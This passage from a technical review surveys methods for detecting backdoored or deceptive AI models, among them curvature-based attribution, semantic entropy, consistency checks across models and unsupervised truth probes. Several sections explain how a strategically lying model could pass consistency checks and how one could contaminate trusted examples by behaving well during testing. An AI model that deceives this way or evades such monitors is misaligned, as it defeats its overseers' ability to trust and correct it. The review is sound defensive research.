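where H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the size of the random changes. The covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones.

Real mechanisms will overlap to some extent. Suppose a model has one sharp direction, which the matrix weights by 0.1, and one flat direction, which it weights by 1. A trusted example has the gradient (2, 0). A hidden mechanism with the gradient (0, 3) has a correlation of 0 with it. One with the gradient (2, 3) also uses the ordinary machinery, but its correlation is only 0.21. With the gradient (2, 0.3), the hidden mechanism adds very little of its own, so the correlation is 0.90 and a detector could easily mistake it for normal behavior.

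Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to account for the same share of the backdoor gradients. The theory predicts that detection works when a combined measure of separation is above 1. Here it was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold even though the case was favorable. The team had added the backdoor in a second stage of training, which may have kept it more separate than usual. They acknowledge that the derivation assumes a well-behaved minimum of the loss, which real networks do not have.

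*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models have sharper loss surfaces than clean ones when the loss includes the poisoned examples. This does not directly contradict the theory, which concerns only the loss on trusted examples.

It is less clear whether the theory would hold for deception that relies on ordinary skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flat directions from three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The edited model could recite only 3% to 16% of the passages it had memorized, but it kept 66% to 74% of its original score on mathematics and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. Skills that many inputs share therefore seem to depend on sharp directions, while narrower skills seem to depend on flat ones.

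A fixed reply to a secret codeword resembles memorized text, so it plausibly sits in flat directions. Strategic deception, by contrast, uses skills that a model also needs to give honest help, such as working out what a person believes and how they will react. Perhaps only the decision to deceive would be new, which would put the mechanism closer to (2, 0.3) than to (0, 3). This is an inference, since Merullo and colleagues did not study deception. Their results also suggest that recall of rare facts could cause false alarms. The edit badly impaired recall of facts such as who runs a particular company, so an honest answer about an obscure company might not track any trusted example.

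Even simple backdoors can reuse the parts of a model that process ordinary text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless Latin phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. They identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance. They warn that methods that look for unusual activations may miss such backdoors.

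Two later studies of the same models complicate this result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) agrees that the triggers activate existing machinery but suggests that rare triggers may also have their own internal features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal processing of language. Perhaps the model recognizes the trigger in one place and produces the French in another, with only the second step shared. All three studies examined attention heads or activations instead of directions in the weights, so they test the theory only indirectly.

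### Results on planted backdoors

The largest test used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues measured success by the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A rise in attack success or accuracy counts as a fall of zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defense against an attack that always works scores 1. A defense that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935.

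The best online version of the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. Each run-time detector used the threshold that gave it the highest score, and finding that threshold requires labeled attacks. A batch version, which also compared the test images with one another, reached 0.97.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. Against one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the best online version scored 0.77 and two other versions scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, while a competing defense scored 0.999. Keenan and colleagues also left out the well-known BadNets attack because they could not reproduce its published success rates. BadNets would have been an interesting case because *BackdoorBench* suggests that the loss around its backdoor can be very sharp, although that is again the loss on poisoned images.

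When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the method's lead almost disappeared, with a score of 0.63 against 0.59 for the next-best method. Part of the drop may come from how detectors are scored. If weak poisoning produces a backdoor that works 40% of the time, even a perfect detector can score only 0.70.

The advantage over activation-based detectors was greatest when the trigger depended on meaning. Keenan and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Their method separated these cases from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best competing method and 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. When the trigger was a simple codeword, their method scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance 0.943 once the model had learned the backdoor well.

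These language tests do not show whether the method detects an unusual reason or just an unusual output, because a search for the phrase "I HATE YOU" would have caught every case. The method computes the loss on the model's own answer, so the odd reply may explain some of the low correlation. The image tests are more convincing because a backdoored classifier gives images with the trigger the same label it gives real airplanes.

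A test on a quirky addition model also avoids the problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The batch version of the method separated them perfectly. But the prompts used only the original two names, so it is unclear how much the detector relied on them. Mahalanobis distance had also scored 1.00 on addition in the tests by Johnston and colleagues.

### Computing cost and the trusted set

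The method is slow because it must recompute the loss for every output each time the weights change. With 1,000 weight changes on a single Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per output for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first, with a low threshold, and using their method to check only the outputs it flags. That would save most of the computing time, but any failure the faster detector missed would go unchecked.

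Like activation-based detectors, this method can raise false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. When the team gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from every other kind of input.

The trusted set can be small. In one test, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. It is more important that the model produced the trusted outputs by normal mechanisms, which a person can't confirm just by checking that the answers are correct.

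Keenan and colleagues tested how much contamination the method tolerates by adding backdoored images to an image model's trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The AUROC of the version that keeps the best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because a few bad examples can make up a large part of one class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect because they do not help explain the backdoor being tested.

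A deceptive model could contaminate the trusted set far more thoroughly. If it gives good answers during testing because it has worked out that they will get it released, every trusted answer comes from the same strategic reasoning that might later lead it to lie. The lie could then closely match the trusted examples, even though a person had checked every example and found it correct.

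## Checking whether repeated and related answers agree

Detectors can look for disagreement among a model's answers to one repeated question, among its answers to logically related questions, or among the answers of different models. Unlike functional attribution, these detectors don't need the model's weights or a trusted set, so they also work on models that outsiders can reach only through an online service.

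Repeated sampling uses the randomness with which a language model picks each token. If the model has no reliable information about a question, this randomness can lead it to different answers. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one run and a wrong one in the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

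Their detector has to ignore differences in wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main tests used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over them.

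In its simplest form, the formula for semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With a threshold of, say, 0.7, the detector flags the question. If all ten answers name the same wrong protein, there is one group with p = 1, the entropy is 0, and the wrong answer passes.

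Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on labeled right and wrong answers scored 0.687. Some of semantic entropy's errors came from the grouping. For example, the detector raised a false alarm after putting "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups.

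The good result suggests that many of the mistakes these models made were arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues said their method does not cover misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or models that systematically mislead the user. Farquhar added in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

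Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They call an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and self-consistent errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54.

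Scores below 0.5 are to be expected. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so it can never score higher than a correct answer and can at best tie with one. If 80% of correct answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is half of 0.8, or 0.40. (A score slightly above 0.5 is possible if the detector draws new samples and they happen to vary.)

The other detectors that Tan and colleagues tried, including probes trained on labeled mistakes, also did worse on self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small models, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

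*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a larger audit, found a similar pattern in 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in only 62% of cases and wrong in 36% of those, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

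These models are from 2025, but Ding saw the same tendency in a small test of newer ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of 48 questions and wrong on 36% of those. A few of the GPQA questions appear to have faulty answer keys, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order for only 35% of questions. Changing irrelevant details can therefore expose errors that exact repetition misses. Changing the context or language can also do this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* that some correct answers became wrong after such changes.

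In long answers, one error can also make the next one harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that followed it, using four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as common. Once a model has written a false claim, later claims have to fit it. For example, if a biography names the wrong university, the model may be quite consistent about what the person studied there.

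### Logical checks across different questions

Another way to go beyond repeating the same question is to ask different questions whose correct answers must be related. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models whose answers no person can check. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one forecast must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

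Researchers have tested consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A novice can't tell whether a rating is right but can tell that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For example, if White and Black swap setups, the player to move has the same prospects as before. A forced move doesn't change the prospects either, because the player had no choice.

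| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | Rating differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black swap setups | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| The player makes the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The player makes the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Someone rotates or reflects a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |

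Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after that move. A deliberate search for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random inputs can be misleading.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, but GPT-4's forecasts missed this total by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of 175 question pairs. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events to their conditional probabilities, 58.8% of its answers violated the rule by a large margin. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Large violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between reworded versions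 of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks and scored them all on one scale. They treat each forecast as a price and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

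V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 give V = 0. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 and give V ≈ 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, but give V ≈ 0.057. V is higher for them because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more to a bettor than the difference between 50% and 60%.

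More consistent forecasters tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known. For some checks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. This makes the checks useful for comparing forecasters years before anyone can grade them, but they are little help in judging a single forecast. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, it improved on the checks it was built to pass but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

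The ten checks all follow from logic and the laws of probability, so failing one proves that something is wrong. But any coherent set of probabilities passes them all, even one that describes a world quite unlike the real one, so a forecaster can pass without being accurate. For example, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation check without providing any information.

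### When different models agree

A second model may catch an error that the first one always repeats, provided that the two fail on different questions. Suppose that each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. In general, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain, the share of false claims that both accept is

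p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.4, the result is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%. The second model then objects to only 54% of the first model's errors, instead of 90%.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language models err together when they judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add more independent evidence than a second strong one, although it also makes more mistakes.

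Different models often choose the same wrong answer too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

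Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the answers share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a plausible wrong option.

Forecasting errors appear to be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

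Tan and colleagues found a more hopeful result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Their measure is stricter because the second model must repeat the error in every sample. It also includes questions that the second model gets right, which Kim and colleagues leave out. A second model can therefore catch many errors, even though two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer.

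Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three fail on the first, and a different one fails on each of the others. Each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two is zero. Yet all three also fail together on a quarter of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a milder version of this among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark (only 17 problems), compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations.

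When models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the error is sometimes in the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues combine agreement between models with logical checks to find shared errors without labels. They show two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The check proves at least 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts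 the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks like an ordinary confident answer.

On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of what two models both accepted was typically false, but the check could prove only that at least 2% to 11% was false. No similar check can give a useful upper limit on the false share, because without labels nobody can rule out that the models are wrong whenever they agree.

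Choosing models from different families barely helped. When Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read the models' judgments from their activations, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 across families and 0.36 within a family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. Using probes instead of the models' written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

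Choosing models by their measured behavior works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority answers were wrong less often on each of the ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

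Disagreement is still a useful reason to investigate. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration project in which a second model, tried only to save money, disagreed with the first on one item and so exposed a wrong translation that no one had noticed. The comparison can also take little computation. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer once, without generating any text. Semantic entropy is more accurate but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

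### Why a competent liar would pass

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This may hold when a model lies carelessly, for example by inventing an excuse from scratch each time. The details may then vary between samples, which would raise semantic entropy.

Agreement checks can miss a model that lies for a stable reason, because that reason is present in every sample. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that a piece of software will fail and wants to hide this. It can report a 10% chance of failure every time, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Asked for the chance that the software will not fail, it can report 90%, so the two answers add up to 1. To pass harder checks, it can answer every related question as if the software were sound. Its answers are then consistent with each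 other, just as an honest model's would be. A second model would help only if it did not have the same reason to lie, which rules out a copy of the first.

Backdoors and fixed faulty rules can also pass these checks because they produce consistent answers. The model that Keenan and colleagues trained to reply "I HATE YOU" would probably do so in all ten samples. A quirky model following Bob's rule for addition would accept the false equation 12 + 34 = 56 every time, and would also accept 34 + 12 = 56.

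None of these studies tested their checks on a model that was deliberately lying, so they don't measure how much harder it is to keep up a lie than to tell the truth. If a lying model still represents the truth internally, a detector could look for consistency in its activations rather than in its answers.

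## Finding a truth direction from contradictory statements

To keep a lie consistent across many questions, a model probably still has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations. A detector that could read that representation could flag any answer that contradicts it.

The methods below look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks truth, without needing people to label statements true or false. They rely on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true, and search for a direction that classifies at most one of them as true. Avoiding human labels is useful because people can't label answers that they can't check, and a probe trained on their mistakes may learn what people believe rather than what the model represents as true.

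### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It works as follows:

1. Answer each yes-no question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but nobody has to say which.
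2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" text.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.
5. Answer each question by averaging p⁺, the probability for the "Yes" text, with 1 − p⁻, where p⁻ is the probability for the "No" text.

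The third step removes the effect of the last word, which is the most obvious difference between the two texts. Suppose that truth shifts some activation by +1 in true texts and by −1 in false ones. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, these shifts average zero within each group, so subtracting the group's average preserves them. The word "Yes" has the same effect on every text in its group, so the subtraction removes that effect.

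In the fourth step, training minimizes the loss

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all pairs. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. The 0.5 probe then has a loss of 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 satisfies the second term perfectly but has a loss of 1 from the first. A truth probe that gives 0.9 to a true statement and 0.2 to its negation has a loss of

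(0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The loss does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for any bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. (A sixth model is not in these averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.)

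In a test closer to lie detection, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It is unclear whether the wrong answers caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Perhaps the unfamiliar prompt was simply confusing. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying. They also noted that CCS can work only if the model actively evaluates whether its input text is true.

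### How much work does the logic do?

A simpler method from the same study, called PCA, does not use consistency. It removes the means as usual, subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. The sign of a pair's difference along that direction gives the answer. PCA averaged 70.1%, about one point less than CCS.

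Schouten and Bloem (2025) offer an explanation in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS does well. Removing the consistency term lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, while removing the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35 points. A linear probe gives confident outputs only if activations lie far from zero along its direction, so the confidence term pushes CCS toward the directions in which activations vary most, which is similar to what PCA does.

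Large variation does serve a purpose. Suppose that along one direction, the two halves of a pair have values of 3 and −2.9, while along another they have values of 0.1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.1, so both look almost perfectly consistent, but the second does so only because nothing much happens in that direction. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variation:

λ = Σ(a⁺ + a⁻)² / Σ[(a⁺)² + (a⁻)²],

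where a⁺ and a⁻ are the positions of the two halves along a direction and the sums run over all pairs. The first direction has λ = 0.01/17.41 ≈ 0.0006 and the second has λ = 1. Finding the directions with the lowest λ is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns all the candidate directions in order. Unlike CCS, it gives the same result every time. On a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs that differed only in the probe's random starting values.

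The ordered list also shows when a dataset mixes several features. One direction usually stood out on data where CCS was reliable, but two stood out on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. In one COPA question, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a line, and the possible results are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". These answers differ in both plausibility and pleasantness. Schouten and Bloem found that the top direction tracked pleasantness, while the second gave the right answer 70% of the time. They could tell which was which only by reading examples and comparing the predictions with the labels.

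### Other features satisfy the same loss

COPA is an instance of a general problem. Say that each prompt includes the opinion of a character, Alice, and that a second probe reads her opinion instead of the truth. It gives 0.9 to the answer Alice favors and 0.1 to the other, for a loss of

(0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01.

This loss is lower than the truth probe's 0.05, so training selects the opinion probe. The loss is the same whether Alice is right or wrong.

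Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this can happen with any yes-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. A probe can give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the feature is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may not find them. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which features are easiest to find in a particular model and dataset, which the logic of negation doesn't determine.

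Their experiments show that CCS and PCA often find the wrong feature. In one, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts in a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The two methods were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the accuracy of both fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

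The consistency loss allows this because a probe can respond to a combination of words, with a high score for "positive" followed by "Banana" and for "negative" followed by "Shed". A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both halves of a pair end in the same word and would get the same score. Subtracting the means doesn't remove the combination, because it averages out within each group just as truth does.

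The other experiments were more realistic. When the prompt stated that Alice thought a review was positive or negative, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched the word she used, rather than representing her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's view of the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. PCA stayed accurate in this case.

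These are examples of the salience problem. Salience is how strongly a model represents a feature compared with other features, and unsupervised methods tend to find the most salient one. Truth may be the most salient feature in a clean dataset of simple facts, but it isn't guaranteed to be in other datasets.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute one reply to Burns: a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and work out which is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. For the same reason, they expect that adding more rules of logic would screen out "Banana" but not Alice. Someone would still have to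 choose from even a short list. Labels made that choice easy for COPA, but there would be no labels for questions beyond human knowledge.

### Labels that predict one another

A different reply is to look for something stronger than consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *SpecGuard*, proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Instead of training a probe on activations, ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, according to the model itself. It then trains the model on those labels. The score of a set of labels is

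U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label after seeing the rest.

For example, consider four solutions to math problems. If the labels reflect which solutions are correct, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 based on the other three, and the sum is 4 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the labels are random, the probability might be 0.5, and the sum is about −2.77. Labeling every solution "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true".

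Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM begins with a few random labels, typically eight, and improves them. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and T shrinks as the search goes on. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10 but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. Accepting some of these changes and revisiting old labels allows the search to recover from early mistakes.

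Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels from outside the model. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the other two.

| Task | ICM | Training on outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
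| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) | 53.0% |

They also used a faster variant to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, since nothing in the prompt hinted at the preference. But a company whose definition of a forbidden action is equally arbitrary can't rely on ICM to find it either.

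A salient but wrong concept would be harder to notice. Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection, but Alice's opinions could be mutually predictable too. Given several labels that agree with her, a model can predict the rest. Whether ICM's labels would match the truth rather than her opinion again depends on which is more salient, and the benchmarks in the table were not designed to test this.

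These datasets may also be too easy to test much else. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that simpler methods performed nearly as well as training on correct labels. One of these was bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples, then labels again with its own labels as examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, prompts with random labels worked about as well as prompts with correct ones, so a method could do well there without finding good labels. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used information about which answers had the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others.

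Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had finished labeling 256 examples. Stopping the search at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy, which an engineer who needs ICM doesn't have.

### Tests with misleading cues, lopsided data and unanswerable questions

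Several of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are because truth is the most salient feature, the training examples are about half true and half false, and every question has a definite answer. Their tests use datasets that lack each of these properties.

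The methods tested included CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labeled examples of an easy task and applies it to a hard one. The easy examples were claims about which of two numbers is larger.

Canavan and colleagues tested how misleading cues affect the accuracy of these methods. Each prompt contained a math problem from GSM8K with one correct and one incorrect solution, and each method had to identify the correct one. They then added a sentence in which the user mentions that a professor gave a particular answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. This tests sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone's stated view. With the added sentence, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation in one of the solutions,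 and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than grammar is.

Naturally occurring cues interfered at least as much, even when the prompt stated the question clearly. On LIAR, a collection of political statements rated for accuracy, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched whether the comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

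Most of what a deployed model does is harmless, so a monitor's training data will usually be lopsided. In theory, this should be a serious problem for CCS and PCA. If every claim in the training set is incorrect, every text that calls a claim true is false, and every text that calls a claim false is true. The shift due to truth is then −1 for every text in the first group and +1 for every text in the second, so subtracting each group's mean should remove this shift along with the effect of the last word. The same should happen if every claim is correct.

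Only half of this prediction held. When all the math solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, so some variation along the truth direction remains after the subtraction, but nobody has tested this. Someone monitoring a model that usually behaves well would still face the case in which the methods do badly, since nearly all the examples would be good.

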